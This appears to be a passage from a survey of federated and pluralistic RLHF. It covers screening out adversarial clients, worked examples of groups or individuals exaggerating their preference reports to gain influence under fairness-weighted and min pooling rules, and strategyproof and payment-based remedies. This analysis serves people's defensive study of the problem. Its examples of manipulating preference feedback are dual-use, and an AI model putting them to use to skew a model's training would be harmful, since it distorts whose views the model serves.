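Jiang, Liu and Sarkar suggest that the server could reject updates that differ too much from those of a few trusted clients, or test a client's preferences on prompts where the safe answer is known. They also propose treating clients as honest if their preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point. The choice of distance would determine which communities count as adversarial, and the rule could exclude a small, sincere group while admitting a careful attacker. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar say that their heuristics do not solve the underlying problem.

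Two other approaches avoid the need to infer a client's motives from its update. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, responding to worries about anonymous participants, suggest that credentialed institutions could take part under data-sharing agreements. This verifies that a client exists, but it excludes communities without an institution to vouch for them. The second approach is personalization. If a client's unusual preferences mainly affect its own model, the server can tolerate them with less risk to others. Even sincere preferences can cause harm, however, for example if they lead a model to give dangerous medical advice.

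### Gaining weight by complaining

Even honest members of a federation may have a reason to misreport, because rules that favour the worst-served group reward any group that appears badly served. Suppose two groups would both give the policy an average score of 0.8. APPA's fairness index is then 1, and the server weights them equally. If one group subtracts 0.2 from every score it returns, the index drops to 0.98, below APPA's threshold of 0.99, and the adaptive weights take effect. Once that group's score history reaches 0.6, it has 88 per cent of the weight. The subtraction doesn't change how the group ranks the answers, so the policy follows its ranking much more closely. If the other group does the same, neither gains, and the worst-group score no longer measures how well the policy serves either group.

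Park and colleagues give an example for the min rule, which here takes the lowest share that anybody assigns to each answer and rescales these shares to add up to 1. Suppose one resident thinks the town's answer on the car ban should be 60 per cent yes, and all the others think 20 per cent. The lowest shares are 0.2 for yes and 0.4 for no, so the result is 33 per cent yes. If the first resident claims to want 87 per cent, the lowest share for no falls to 0.13 and the result rises to about 60 per cent, which is what that resident really wants. The false claim has the same effect however many other residents there are. With ten residents and plain averaging, the result would be 24 per cent, and even a claim of 100 per cent would raise it only to 28.

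A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method that maximizes the sum of rewards is strategyproof. They also prove that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, get as little as $1/k$ of the achievable average reward. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. They avoid this worst case by making further assumptions, mainly that a policy can vary each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much weight each person gives each feature and takes the median of each weight across people, which makes it approximately strategyproof. Taking the median removes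 the effect of exaggeration by a few people, along with the effect of their sincere strong feelings.

Park and colleagues make honesty worthwhile by charging people for their influence. Each person $i$ reports a distribution $P_i$ over the answers. The server picks the distribution $p^*$ with the smallest total distance $d$ from all the reports, and charges

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p^*)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p)$$

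(The published formula has $P_i$ where it needs $P_j$.) The charge is the amount by which person $i$'s report leaves everyone else worse off. A person who wants to minimize their own distance from the result plus the charge therefore also wants to minimize everyone's total distance. The server minimizes that total for them if they report truthfully.

In this example, there are ten residents and distance is measured as the squared difference. If the resident who wants 60 per cent says so honestly, the result is 24 per cent. That resident's distance is 0.130 and the charge is 0.014, for a total of 0.144. If the resident claims to want 100 per cent, the distance falls to 0.102 but the charge rises to 0.058, for a worse total of 0.160.

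The mechanism assumes that people weigh dissatisfaction against the charge in the same units, and that the server knows how their dissatisfaction grows with distance. Park and colleagues extend the result to a family of pooling rules, but each rule needs its own distance measure, and real people's dissatisfaction may not follow it. The mechanism also needs someone who can collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest a government that taxes contributors or a company that adjusts their pay, but neither fits a voluntary federation of clinics very well.

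The charges also fall mainly on people with unusual views, because their honest reports move the result furthest from what others want. In the example, the dissenting resident pays 81 times as much as each of the other nine.
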